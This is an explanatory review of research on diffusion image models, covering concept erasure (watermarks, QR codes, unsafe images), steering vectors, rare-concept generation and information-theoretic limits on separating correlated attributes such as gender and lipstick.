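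How much of the model Geom-Erasing trains depends on the situation. To clean up the original Stable Diffusion, the researchers collected 5,000 prompts that had produced watermarks and trained only the embeddings of the added words, leaving the image network's weights unchanged. This is still close to steering, except that the negative prompt now contains words fitted to the model's own watermarks. When a user fine-tunes the model on a collection that contains the unwanted concept, Geom-Erasing trains the whole image network on the corrected captions.

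### Results

For the second situation, Liu and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first has about 800 Pokémon pictures, with QR codes pasted onto a quarter of the training images. The second has 160,000 web photographs, half of them watermarked, and the third has a million web images that all contain text. The test captions came from images without the unwanted concept. The table shows the share of generated images that contained the concept and, for comparison, the share of images generated from the I2P prompts that were unsafe.

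| Method | Original model: unsafe images | Original model: watermarks | After fine-tuning: watermarks | After fine-tuning: QR codes | After fine-tuning: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 39% | 11.1% | 30.4% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Negative prompt | 16% | 11.1% | 27.7% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| SLD, strong | 13% | 9.9% | 32.6% | 70.3% | 66.1% |
| ESD | 19% | 11.3% | 29.0% | 17.6% | 38.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | – | 10.8% | 30.8% | 80.4% | 74.8% |
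| Geom-Erasing | 9% | 7.3% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% |

The contrast is clearest in the first two columns, where negative prompting, SLD and ESD each cut unsafe images by at least half but removed no more than about a tenth of the watermarks. The methods themselves therefore worked, and the problem was specific to watermarks.

ESD succeeded with QR codes but worsened image quality, raising FID from an already poor 65.8 to 91.0. Liu and colleagues explain that ESD trains the model away from the images it used to generate, whatever they contain. When three quarters of those images have QR codes, this removes many codes along with much that should have stayed.

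Geom-Erasing did best in every column, and its FID for the QR-code set was 41.4. Its lead on unsafe images is less impressive because the comparison leaves out SLD's maximum setting, which also reached 9% in tests by Schramowski and colleagues, and false alarms could account for much of that figure. For QR codes and text, the same detector supplied the training labels and scored the results, so any QR code it can't recognise would go unlabelled in training and uncounted in the test.

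Most of the improvement after fine-tuning came from the captions, not from steering. In tests on the watermark set without a negative prompt, adding only the name to the captions lowered the share of watermarked outputs from 30.4% to 17.0%. Adding only the location words lowered it to 11.2%, and adding both lowered it to 7.4%. Also weighting the loss brought it to 7.2%. Presumably, once the captions account for the watermarks, the network learns to draw them mainly when the prompt contains those words. Putting the new words into the negative prompt reduced the share to 5.0%, but FID worsened from 6.42 to 6.99.

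Fine-tuning on photographs without watermarks gave 7.1%, almost the same as corrected captions alone, so someone with a good watermark detector could consider discarding the flagged pictures. However, this would remove every picture from the text dataset, and it doesn't repair a model that has already learned from such pictures. In the original Stable Diffusion, where only the new words were trained, Geom-Erasing removed only about a third of the watermarks, but this shows that the frozen network could respond to a better "name" for watermarks than the English word.

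The detector doesn't have to be precise about location. When the researchers shifted the location words at random, the method kept working until the overlap with the true squares fell to about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. But the method requires a suitable detector, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Someone also has to notice the unwanted concept first to know which detector to use.

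### Words that don't reach the picture

Two papers from 2026 examine other gaps between words and images. In the first, the prompt names an attribute but the picture lacks it. Asked for a purple Earth, Stable Diffusion 3.0 tends to draw the usual blue and green one. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, attribute this partly to the text encoder. It processes the prompt in layers, and normally the image network receives only the final layer's output, c_f. Since c_f depends on the prompt Y only through the output of an earlier layer, c_h, it can't contain more information about the prompt:

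I(Y; c_h) ≥ I(Y; c_f)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides of the formula may be equal, so it doesn't prove that any information is lost. It also doesn't show that the image network can use the information in the earlier layer, so the support for the method comes from its results.

The method adds a little of the early output back:

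c̃ = c_f + 0.2 · c_h

The program takes c_h from the first layer and uses the mixture only in the early denoising steps, then returns to c_f when the layout begins to settle. The method requires no training. Won and colleagues tested it on 504 prompts that alter things with one fixed appearance, such as a glass Saturn or a knitted Mona Lisa. They asked a separate model whether each picture showed what the prompt described, and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. The average for Stable Diffusion 3.0 rose from 0.625 to 0.707, and the largest gain was 19.1 percentage points, for landmarks in unusual materials. Scores barely changed on more ordinary prompts. Google's newer Nano Banana Pro scored 0.819 without the method, but it still failed to draw a pentagon-shaped Moon.

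Won and colleagues did not test watermarks or any other unnamed concept. They describe features that appear unrequested as the complementary problem. Their method might not help with such features. It recovers what the text encoder has computed about a word, but the image network may never have learned to connect the word "watermark" with what watermarks look like, and an earlier layer of the encoder can't supply that connection.

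The second paper, *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), is about concepts that have a working name that covers them only in part. For example, a user can ask for a banana by describing a yellow fruit that monkeys love. Even the embedding of the word is only one of many inputs that lead to the concept. When the researchers mixed a moderate amount of random noise into the embedding of "nudity", the number of unsafe images fell only from 100 to 91.

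Many fine-tuning methods nevertheless use a single keyword to specify what to remove. Pham and colleagues replace it with about 20 prompts that put the target in different contexts c, and train the new model ε′ to reduce

‖ε′(c + target) − ε(c + substitute)‖²

where ε is the original model. To remove the actor Henry Cavill, for instance, the new model's prediction for "Henry Cavill waving" should match the original's for "a man waving". When the researchers removed ten celebrities at once, this lowered ESD's average resemblance score from 11.8 to 5.5, on a scale from 0 to 100.

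Varying the training prompts helped less reliably when the test prompt left out the name. After removing Mario, the researchers asked for a short Italian plumber with a red hat and a moustache in a Nintendo-style cartoon. One method, UCE, had scored 9.6 on prompts that named Mario, but it scored 77.3 on the description and did even worse with the varied prompts, at 84.6. The varied prompts also worsened the results for ESD and a method called ACE, but improved them for the other two of the five methods. Varying the context around a name evidently doesn't ensure that training covers descriptions that omit the name.

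Pham and colleagues tested celebrities, objects, Mario, nudity and one artist's style, but not watermarks. The model responds to the name of each concept they tested, and the method depends on this because, before training, it discards any candidate prompt that doesn't consistently produce the target. If asking for a watermark has as little effect as Liu and colleagues found, few prompts using the word would pass that check.

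## Coloured shapes and what steering can reach

The watermark experiments varied the training pictures but not the captions, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues varied both. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of coloured shapes, so they could control how often a concept appeared, what it appeared with and whether the captions named it. They then measured reachability, the share of outputs that contain the wanted combination, for plain prompts and for steering.

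Steering worked fairly well for rare concepts and for concepts that had always appeared together, but badly for concepts that the captions had left out.

### The pictures, the models and the vectors

Each picture is 64 pixels square and shows two shapes on a black background, one partly covering the other, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The shapes are circles, triangles and squares, the colours are red, green and blue, and the two shapes never have the same colour. That gives 9 pairs of shapes and 6 pairs of colours, or 54 combinations, with 1,000 images of each. When the researchers cut images from some combinations, they added images to the others to keep the total near 54,000.

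The researchers trained four models on each version of the dataset, from different random starting points, and averaged the results. They generated 100 images for each measurement and used three classifiers to identify the back shape, the front shape and the two colours. An image counted as a success only if both shapes and both colours matched, so an image with a missing shape was a failure. On 5,400 images that people had labelled, the classifiers were right 96.63% of the time. Those images came from models trained on balanced data, so the classifiers may do worse on the messier output of the other models.

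To steer, the researchers fitted a vector v to pictures of the target combination by minimising the average squared error in the network's noise prediction:

‖ε − ε(x_t, t, y, v)‖²

Here y is the starting prompt, and ε, x_t and t mean the same as in ordinary training. If the prompt is "a triangle behind a green square" and all the pictures show red triangles, the vector has to make the triangle red.

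They tried adding the vector v to the text embedding, where it has 5,120 numbers, and to the bottleneck, where it has 8,192. The bottleneck is the middle of the network, where the internal version of the picture is smallest.

With the balanced dataset, prompts and text-embedding steering both reached the target more than 90% of the time. Bottleneck steering did worse the more concepts it had to change, so in most later tests the researchers started from a prompt that already described the target. They also left a single combination out of training, such as a green triangle behind a blue square. The models could generally still draw it, and a plain prompt worked best. Leaving out a combination evidently does little harm if its parts appear freely in other combinations.

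### When a concept is rare

The target in the scarcity test was a red triangle behind a green square. In separate runs, the researchers reduced the number of images with red at the back, a triangle at the back, green in front or a square in front. Each of these four features appears in a third of the balanced dataset.

Reachability fell slowly as the concept became rarer, then sharply once it was in fewer than about 1% of the images, or 540. The models needed surprisingly few examples. If the researchers thinned out the 18 combinations with a red back shape evenly, only about 30 of the 540 images would have shown the target itself.

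Steering reduced the drop in success, most noticeably for the two shapes. When no training picture had a square in front, prompts failed completely, but text-embedding steering still reached the target more than half the time. The training pictures showed squares only at the back, where the other shape could cover up to about 40% of the square, so the models had to move the square forward and fill in the hidden part. For some of these unseen positions, though, neither prompts nor steering scored much above zero.

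The 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to large models. The researchers cite Samuel and colleagues (2024), who counted about 52,000 captions containing the word "beaker" in Stable Diffusion's English training data. That is less than 0.003% of more than two billion images, yet the model sometimes draws a beaker when asked. The experiment also can't show whether the threshold depends on a concept's share of the images or on the number of examples, because the size of the shapes dataset never changed.

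### When the captions leave something out

Next, the researchers kept the pictures balanced but removed information from the captions. The pictures still included red triangles behind green squares, but the caption for one might be only "a triangle behind a green square".

The table shows how many combinations fit each kind of caption, and how often a model would produce the right one if it picked among them at random.

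| Factors named | Example caption | Combinations that fit | Success by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a red triangle behind a green square | 1 | 100% |
| 3 (back colour missing) | a triangle behind a green square | 2 | 50% |
| 3 (front shape missing) | a red triangle behind a green shape | 3 | 33% |
| 2 | a green square | 6 | 17% |
| 1 | a square | 18 | 6% |
| 0 | (empty) | 54 | 2% |

When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues gave the models full descriptions as prompts, the images matched the prompts on the factors that the training captions had named, and the other factors varied more or less at random. For example, the word "red" in the prompt had little effect on the back shape if the captions had never mentioned that shape's colour.

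Steering always improved on this, but only modestly, and applying the vector to the text embedding again worked better. Averaged over ten target combinations, reachability was below 30% for models whose captions named fewer than two factors, even though the researchers fitted the vectors to pictures that all showed the right colour and shape.

The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test with full-length starting prompts, which made the steering vector the same size for every model. They checked this because shorter captions produce shorter text embeddings, which limit the size of the vector and could have explained steering's poor results.

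They conclude that captions shape how a model organises what it learns. A plausible reason is that a network trained without colour words doesn't need colour information from the text. It sets the colour from the random noise it starts with, and nothing in training pushes it to develop a separate control for colour. This would also explain why Stable Diffusion can draw watermarks but doesn't respond to the word "watermark".

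### When two concepts always come together

To create a learned association between colour and shape, the researchers built a dataset in which the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle. They then tried to use steering to produce the two kinds of back shape missing from the dataset: blue shapes that aren't circles, such as a blue square, and circles that aren't blue, such as a red circle.

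Prompts failed to separate the two concepts, but steering did so fairly well, especially in the text embedding. The results are plotted without exact figures, but steering's advantage is clear. Although the training data never showed blue without a circle at the back, these models had learned enough to draw one without the other.

The researchers then gradually added pictures with blue squares and triangles at the back. Reachability for these shapes rose quickly after only a few examples, much as in the scarcity test. Reachability for circles in other colours also tended to rise, although the researchers had added no pictures of them. When blue and circle always appear together, the network can treat either word as a sign of both. From a few blue squares, it can learn that "blue" refers only to the colour and "circle" to the shape. A second experiment, which tied red to triangles in front,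 gave similar but noisier results.

This suggests that adding examples of one concept alone can help to free the other from the association, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to weaken an association in real data. But the association in the experiment held only for the back shape. The front shape could still be a blue square or a red circle, so the models could learn from it that colour and shape vary independently. An association that holds throughout a dataset might be much harder to undo.

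Blue and circle also have no visual features in common, so the experiment can't show what steering does about overlap in meaning.

### Photographs

Coloured shapes are much simpler than photographs, so the researchers repeated the tests with 16,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They used two factors, man or woman and hat or no hat, and captions such as "a woman wearing a hat".

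Reachability for men in hats followed a similar pattern, dropping sharply once fewer than about 1% of the pictures, or about 160, showed a hat. Reachability was about 50% when the captions left out one factor and about 25% when they left out both. These rates match chance, so steering contributed almost nothing.

The researchers also paired men with hats and women with bare heads. Adding bareheaded men made that combination suddenly easier to reach and gradually improved the results for women in hats. Steering looks slightly better than it should in the hat-scarcity and pairing tests because the charts show the better result from the two steering locations.

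For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers couldn't change the training data. They picked three prompts that tend to fail and guessed why each one does. Beakers are rare in the training data. Captions rarely give a walking direction. "Walking left" and "walking right" combined appear in about 1,000 captions, while "walking" appears in more than 3.4 million. Photographs of rainbows are almost always in colour. For each concept, they fitted a vector to 200 suitable images and compared 50 pictures with and without it.

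Steering worked well for beakers, as it turned unrelated pictures into beakers and left existing beakers nearly unchanged. For people walking left, it often did nothing, and some people turned to the right, even though nobody in the 200 images was facing that way. Some of the black-and-white rainbows came out as grey arcs, some kept their colours, and others faded or vanished. A few turned into something like woodgrain, perhaps because woodgrain also has light and dark bands.

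These results fit the experiments with shapes, but they are weak evidence on their own. The paper shows seven examples per concept and gives no success rates, and the explanations for the original failures are hypotheses. Some of the 200 images may also have come from Stable Diffusion itself, which was one of the researchers' sources.

### Steering instead of new data

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that developers can use steering to give users better controls and avoid expensive retraining and data curation. Their results support this for rare and tied concepts. A model has often learned more than a prompt can bring out, and fitting a few thousand numbers takes far less computation than retraining a large network. For a user who needs a picture of a beaker today, steering is also more practical than waiting for a better-balanced version of Stable Diffusion.

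However, the method needs pictures of the target combination, which the researchers acknowledge may be hard to obtain. Their vector for beakers took 200 images, and the threshold in the shapes dataset was only 540. Someone with enough pictures to fit a vector may already have much of a small training set. Steering therefore saves more work on retraining than on finding data. A different combination would also generally need its own pictures and vector.

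Missing captions are the other obstacle. The experiments by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that describing the existing pictures more fully would improve reachability far more than any vector they tried. In their lay summary, they also call the quality of training data critical. They introduced one problem at a time, but a concept in real data can easily be rare, missing from captions and tied to something else all at once.

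### Rare combinations without example pictures

Some newer methods don't need pictures of the target. They are meant for prompts such as "a hairy frog", which combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Image models often fail at these because they overfit to frequent co-occurrences (*RADIANCE*, 2026).

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, build on an earlier method called R2F, in which a language model suggests a more common phrase, here "a hairy animal". The image generator alternates between the two prompts while the picture takes shape, then continues with the rare one alone. Lee and colleagues decide when to switch by watching the network's attention to the words. They also change the pooled embedding, a single list of numbers that summarises the whole prompt. If c_r is the embedding of the rare phrase and c_f that of the frequent one, they compute

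Δ = c_r − (c_f · c_r / ‖c_f‖²) · c_f

This removes the part of the rare phrase's embedding that points in the same direction as the frequent phrase's. The remainder is roughly what "frog" adds to "animal", and the program mixes some of it into the frequent phrase's embedding.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.0 with RareBench, a set of 320 unusual prompts in eight categories. They used GPT-4o to score how well each picture matched its prompt. The average score was 61.5 out of 100 for the plain model, 75.7 with R2F and 83.1 with the new method. The steering strength still had to be set carefully, because when they raised it too far in one example, the rare attribute appeared but the crocodile that was supposed to have it began to deteriorate.

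Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, steer with noise predictions instead. For "a hairy octopus", they compare the prediction for the full prompt with the one for "an octopus" and add the difference to ordinary guidance:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(rare) − ε(∅)] + k · [ε(rare) − ε(common)]

Suppose one of the network's outputs is 0.10 for the empty prompt, 0.30 for the octopus and 0.32 for the hairy octopus, and that s and k are both 5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 5 × 0.22 = 1.20. Of the total shift of 1.10, the octopus accounts for 1.00 and the hair for only 0.10. The extra term adds another 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, which doubles the hair's contribution without changing the octopus's.

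Using "an octopus" as a negative prompt gives a different result, 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.40. The hair still contributes 0.10, as it did under ordinary guidance, but the octopus now contributes only 0.20. The test results agree with this arithmetic. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score for unusual properties was 80.0 without special steering, 79.5 with the negative prompt and 93.0 with the full method. For prompts that join several objects, the negative prompt lowered the score from 77.0 to 66.5, while the full method raised it to 87.0.

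The full method also uses the outline of an ordinary octopus to stop strong steering from distorting the animal. The outline contributes less than the guidance term, since the score for unusual properties was already 89.5 without it. In tests on SDXL, generating an image took about twice as long as with the plain model.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. Jiang and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.0 with and without R2F, but used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the judge. Averaged over the same eight categories, R2F improved the score by only about 1.5 points, compared with 14 points in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The teams' settings may also have differed. The size of the improvement is uncertain, and scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

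Both methods rely on parts that the model has already learned. Jiang and colleagues report that their method, which is meant for uncommon pairings of common attributes and objects, struggles with abstract ideas such as an "aura". Methods like these can often work without example pictures when the combination is rare, but they probably can't help with a concept that the model has never associated with any words.

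### Reaching a concept and keeping it out

A steering method that works half the time can still be very useful to someone who wants a particular picture. If reachability is 50% and the user generates five images, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is right, and the user can pick that one.

The same arithmetic works against an operator who wants to keep a concept out. If a method keeps nudity out of 99% of images for some prompt, the chance that nudity appears at least once in 500 images is more than 99%. The operator can't ignore the failures, because a user has already seen them.

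Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues didn't test suppression. Their closest test was the black-and-white rainbow, where the vector had to remove the colour from the picture. In some images it removed the rainbow too, which would count as collateral damage if the aim were only to suppress colour.

Their findings on rare concepts also make suppression look harder. Below the 1% threshold, prompts rarely produced the concept, but steering with a fitted vector often still could. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable pictures can fit such a vector. So an operator who finds that prompts no longer produce a concept can't conclude that the model is unable to draw it.

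## Faces and the limit on separating correlated attributes

Steering failed on watermarks and unnamed shapes because the model lacked a usable signal for them. Correlated attributes cause a different problem, which remains even if the model represents both attributes perfectly. In many photograph collections, a viewer can guess from lipstick that a face belongs to a woman, so a method that hides gender completely must also make the lipstick harder to see.

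### How much can remain

Let A be the attribute to erase, B the one to keep and Z the edited representation. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(B) is the uncertainty about B before anyone has looked at anything:

H(B) = −Σ p(b) · log₂ p(b)

A yes-or-no attribute that is present half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(B|A) is the average uncertainty about B that remains once A is known. The mutual information between Z and B is I(Z;B) = H(B) − H(B|Z).

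If the erasure is perfect, Z is independent of A, so I(Z;A) = 0. It follows that

I(Z;B) ≤ I(Z;A,B) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;B|A) = I(Z;B|A) ≤ H(B|A)

The first step holds because Z carries at least as much information about A and B together as about B alone. The second step uses the chain rule to split that joint information into the information Z carries about A and the information it adds about B once A is known. The first term is zero, and the second can't exceed H(B|A), the uncertainty about B given A.

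As an example, take an imaginary collection of 1,000 faces in which gender and lipstick go together 90% of the time.

| | Lipstick | No lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 450 | 50 |
| Men | 50 | 450 |

Half the faces wear lipstick, so H(B) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the gender, the remaining uncertainty is

H(B|A) = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Erasing gender leaves at most 0.47 bits of information about lipstick. If the two attributes always agreed, H(B|A) would be zero, and erasing one would erase the other completely. If the collection had 250 faces in each cell, gender would provide no information about lipstick, and the maximum would be 1 bit.

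No method can reach this ceiling; the most that any can keep here is 0.2 bits. One way to keep that much is to leave lipstick readable in only 200 faces, 50 from each cell, and give the other 800 the same neutral code. Each code then covers as many women as men, so it reveals nothing about gender. A viewer can read lipstick correctly in the 200 faces and has to guess for the rest, getting about 600 of the 1,000 right.

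No predictor that uses Z can exceed this 60%. Suppose one predicts "lipstick" for a share t of the women. Because Z is independent of gender, it must do the same for a share t of the men. It can then be correct for at most t + 0.1 of the women and (1 − t) + 0.1 of the men. These bounds average 0.6 for any t. Before the erasure, a predictor that used only gender would have been correct 90% of the time.

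The limit depends on the collection of faces, not on the network. An operator could design the edit on a balanced collection, leave lipstick fully readable, and then apply the edit to the original 1,000 faces. Anyone could still guess gender from lipstick correctly 90% of the time. This leak matters if the aim is to hide people's gender from whoever receives the data, but it does no harm if the aim is an image generator that will put lipstick on anyone.

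### What perfect erasure has to give up

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a related bound for the whole representation instead of a single attribute. If X is the original representation and Z is independent of A, then

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

The proof also uses the chain rule and assumes that the method computes Z from X alone, without access to A, and that every quantity has finitely many possible values. The paper also assumes that no representation occurs in more than one group, so X reveals A with certainty, and that X has more possible values than A. Under these conditions, perfect erasure is always possible, even if the only way is to discard information.

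The paper argues that reaching the bound also requires both groups' representations to have the same list of probabilities, in any order. If women's representations have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, men's must too. The method can then pair each representation with an equally probable one from the other group and give both the same code. When the probabilities don't match, it assigns codes partly at random. This still hides the group perfectly but keeps less of X.

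The lipstick example meets the matching condition if X consists of only the two attributes, since each gender has one common case (90%) and one rare case (10%). The pairing groups women with lipstick with men without it, and groups the two rare cases together, so Z records only whether a face is typical for its gender. This preserves 0.47 bits about X, the most that the bound allows, but nothing about lipstick, because half the faces with each value of Z wear it. A method can therefore preserve as much information about X as possible and still lose the attribute that someone wanted to keep.

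On artificial data with matching groups, the paper's method reached the bound. With unmatched groups, it still erased the attribute perfectly but fell short of the bound, as expected. Real data are harder because the method has to estimate the probabilities from a limited sample. It left less information about gender in word embeddings, and less about religion in embeddings of online comments for a toxicity classifier, than earlier methods did, but it didn't remove all of it.

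### Erasing what a linear predictor can use

Perfect erasure has to work against every possible way of reading Z. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, is designed to work only against linear predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. This narrower goal allows an exact formula and the smallest possible change to the representation.

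Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, restate its two main results. The first is that a linear predictor judged by its squared error can learn nothing about A exactly when the covariance between the representation and A is zero. For a yes-or-no attribute, this means that the two groups have the same average representation. The second result concerns edits of the form PX + b. Among all those that bring the covariance to zero, LEACE finds the one with the smallest average squared change, E‖PX + b − X‖²:

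P = I − W⁺(WC)(WC)⁺W

b = E[X] − P · E[X]

Here C is the covariance between X and A. The matrix W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. LEACE rescales the representation, deletes the direction that separates the two averages, and then reverses the rescaling.

Suppose each face in the example is represented by a pair of numbers (a, b), where a is +1 for women and −1 for men, and b is +1 with lipstick and −1 without. LEACE turns (a, b) into (0, b − 0.8a). The second number becomes 0.2 for women with lipstick, −1.8 for women without it, 1.8 for men with it and −0.2 for men without it. Its average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0 for women, and it is also 0 for men.

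Linear regression recovers nothing about gender from these numbers, as LEACE guarantees. But the rule "above zero means a woman" classifies 90% of the faces correctly, and a rule with three cut-offs classifies all of them correctly. Lipstick is also still fully readable for the same reason. The information bound doesn't apply because Z is not independent of A.

After linear erasure of A, a linear predictor can explain at most 1 − r² of the variation in B, where r is the correlation between A and B. In the example, this is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, down from 100% before the erasure. The next section uses horses and donkeys to describe the geometric form of this conflict.

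Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the usual way of deleting a concept with a steering vector is a special case of LEACE. The two methods are equivalent when the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the usual method changes them more than necessary. In the lipstick example, it moves the pair of numbers by an average squared distance of 1.78, compared with 1.64 for LEACE.

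Their own method, MidSteer, extends this approach to replacing one concept with another. If C₁ marks pictures of horses and C₂ marks pictures of motorcycles, they look for the smallest edit f that satisfies

Cov(f(X), C₁) = Cov(X, C₂)

After the edit, the activations are related to the label "horse" as they were previously related to the label "motorcycle". If C₂ never occurs, the right-hand side of the formula is zero and the formula reduces to LEACE. MidSteer can't meaningfully be applied if the first concept has no covariance with the activations, as could happen with the word "watermark".

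The researchers compared MidSteer on the image generator SDXL with ordinary steering and with a version of LEACE adapted to swap concepts. When the prompt named a horse, all three methods produced a motorcycle about equally well. Ordinary steering and the adapted LEACE also turned motorcycles into horses. For prompts that named a motorcycle, the score for how well the picture matched that word fell from 70.7 to about 53 with each of these two methods, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

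Pictures of cows changed less than with ordinary steering, with an FID of 23.9 instead of 42.7 relative to the unsteered pictures. However, pictures of legislators, chosen as an unrelated concept, changed slightly more (27.2 instead of 24.6). Evidently, making the smallest change to the activations doesn't always change the picture least.

The results for replacing violence with peace are also mixed. At the highest strength in the main comparison, MidSteer lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, while ordinary steering lowered it to 20.8. But ordinary steering scored slightly higher for peace and changed the pictures less.

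### Removing "Male" from face embeddings

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested erasure on the CelebA photographs, which come with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Male", "Smiling" and "Wearing Lipstick". They edited CLIP's embeddings of the photographs and did not generate any pictures. For each label, they measured how well a newly trained neural network, called a probe, could still predict it after the erasure. They also measured how much accuracy other probes lost on the five labels most correlated with the erased label and, separately, on the five least correlated.

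The method, MANCE, targets nonlinear traces of the attribute. It trains a probe to predict the attribute and moves each embedding to weaken that prediction. The embedding may move only in directions in which similar, unedited embeddings vary, and each step can cover at most a tenth of the average distance to these neighbours. These limits assume that natural embeddings fill only a thin region of the space and that leaving it would damage other attributes. MANCE takes 60 such steps and trains a new probe after every eight. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes two further directions in which the groups' spread differs.

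The five labels least correlated with "Male" were narrow eyes, blurry, straight hair, receding hairline and pale skin, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.10. MANCE++ and an earlier nonlinear method, Obliviator, both reduced the gender probe's accuracy to chance (the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer), while accuracy on these five labels fell by at most one percentage point on average. LEACE left the gender probe 37.3 points above chance.

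The five most correlated labels were lipstick (0.80), heavy makeup (0.68), no beard (0.52), attractive (0.45) and five o'clock shadow (0.42). With these labels, no MANCE++ edit kept the loss within one point. At a limit of three or five points, its best edit still left the gender probe 37.3 points above chance, the same as LEACE alone. No Obliviator edit met any of these limits. The best result at the five-point limit came from an older method, IGBP, which left the probe 33.0 points above chance.

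Given the information bound, it's likely that no method could have passed this test with a loss of five points. For balanced attributes, a correlation of 0.80 means that they agree 90% of the time, as in the example with 1,000 faces. Perfect erasure of gender would then limit accuracy on lipstick to 60%. A probe that was originally 90% accurate on lipstick would lose 30 points, so the average over the five labels would fall by 6 points even with no loss on the other four. This is only a rough estimate, because CelebA's labels aren't exactly balanced and defeating one probe is easier than achieving independence.

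The table shows how many of the 40 labels each method brought to within half a point of chance.

| Average loss allowed | LEACE, least correlated | Obliviator, least correlated | MANCE++, least correlated | LEACE, most correlated | Obliviator, most correlated | MANCE++, most correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15 | 15 | 35 | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 points | 16 | 29 | 39 | 16 | 15 | 28 |
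| 5 points | 16 | 37 | 40 | 16 | 30 | 33 |
| 10 points | 16 | 38 | 40 | 16 | 34 | 36 |

With the most correlated labels and a limit of five points, MANCE++ missed the target on seven labels, one of them very narrowly. The other six were "Male", lipstick, heavy makeup, smiling, high cheekbones and attractive. Most of these are strongly correlated with one another, so the failures are mostly where the bound is tightest. The correlation between lipstick and heavy makeup is 0.82, and the correlation between smiling and high cheekbones is 0.69.

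The successes are less certain. Each test used only 300 pictures, and the researchers picked the best step for each method by its score on those same pictures, which favours lucky results. Accuracy can also miss remaining information about rare attributes. If 2% of faces are bald, a probe that always predicts "not bald" scores at chance, though the embeddings may still contain some information about baldness. Avitan and colleagues also point out that a method that destroyed the entire embedding would pass the test with the least correlated labels.

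When two attributes are less strongly correlated, it is easier to erase one while preserving the other. In a test on short biographies, the researchers erased gender from the activations of 13 language models and measured how well a probe could still predict the person's profession. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe identified gender correctly 74% of the time on average, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common gender. MANCE++ reduced accuracy on gender to chance for 12 of the 13 models, while accuracy on profession fell by no more than five points.

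### When the examples are at fault

Not every link between two attributes comes from this limit. The age direction built from young women and old men, which changed people's gender as well, is an avoidable fault of the examples. If the two attributes roughly add up in the embedding, the direction comes out as

d = d_age + (q − p) · d_gender

where q is the share of men among the old examples and p the share among the young ones. With only young women and old men, q − p is 1 and the whole gender direction gets mixed in. With the same share of men in both groups it is 0, even if that share isn't half.

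Ekin and Gandelsman reduce the problem in two ways. They ask a language model to write balanced pairs, such as "a shot of a young person" and "a shot of an old person". They also average the embeddings of only the words that carry the attribute, here "young" and "old", so the rest of the prompt has less influence on the direction. In the few images they show, changing the person's age then has much less effect on gender, but they don't measure how much of the gender shift remains.

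Balanced pairs can't remove an association that the text encoder has learned, such as one between the word "old" and men. An operator can check for this by rebuilding the direction from balanced pairs and seeing whether the gender still changes.

Balancing the examples can also be the wrong choice. In the lipstick example, LEACE adjusts the lipstick number because women and men in the collection wear lipstick at different rates. On a balanced collection, it would delete the gender number and leave the lipstick number unchanged. That is better for changing one attribute at a time, but lipstick would still predict gender in the original collection.

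## Horses, donkeys and thirteen removal methods

Horses and donkeys pose much the same problem as gender and lipstick, except that the animals are linked by their shapes. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that any method that reliably stops a model from drawing horses must also worsen its drawings of donkeys, and that the damage grows with the overlap between the two concepts inside the network. They support this with a theorem and tests of thirteen removal methods.

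The tests show a trade-off in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The theorem is weaker than it looks because its proof assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

### Measuring the overlap

To locate a prompt p inside the network, Wang and colleagues stop halfway through the 50 denoising steps and read the output of the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network. Averaging it over the picture leaves one list of numbers, Φ(p). The activation region of a concept c contains the lists for every prompt that leads to a picture of c:

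R_c = {Φ(p) : the image generated from p contains c}

A prompt can belong to the horse region without mentioning a horse. For example, "a jockey at the racetrack" belongs there if the generated picture has a horse in it.

Separate points have no volume, so the definition surrounds each one with a ball of radius ρ. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's enlarged region that the enlarged regions of other concepts also cover:

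κ = vol(target's region ∩ all other regions) / vol(target's region)

A concept that stands entirely apart has a κ of 0, and one that other concepts cover completely has a κ of 1.

Nobody can compute such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers estimate κ from samples. They start with ten plausible neighbours for each target and keep those whose average activation is close to the target's. They then run the same 50 sentences for every concept, changing only the concept word. The estimate is the share of the target's points that lie within a distance ρ of a neighbour's point, where ρ is the median distance between two of the target's own points. A horse prompt therefore counts as overlapping if some neighbour's prompt is at least as close to it as horse prompts typically are to each other.

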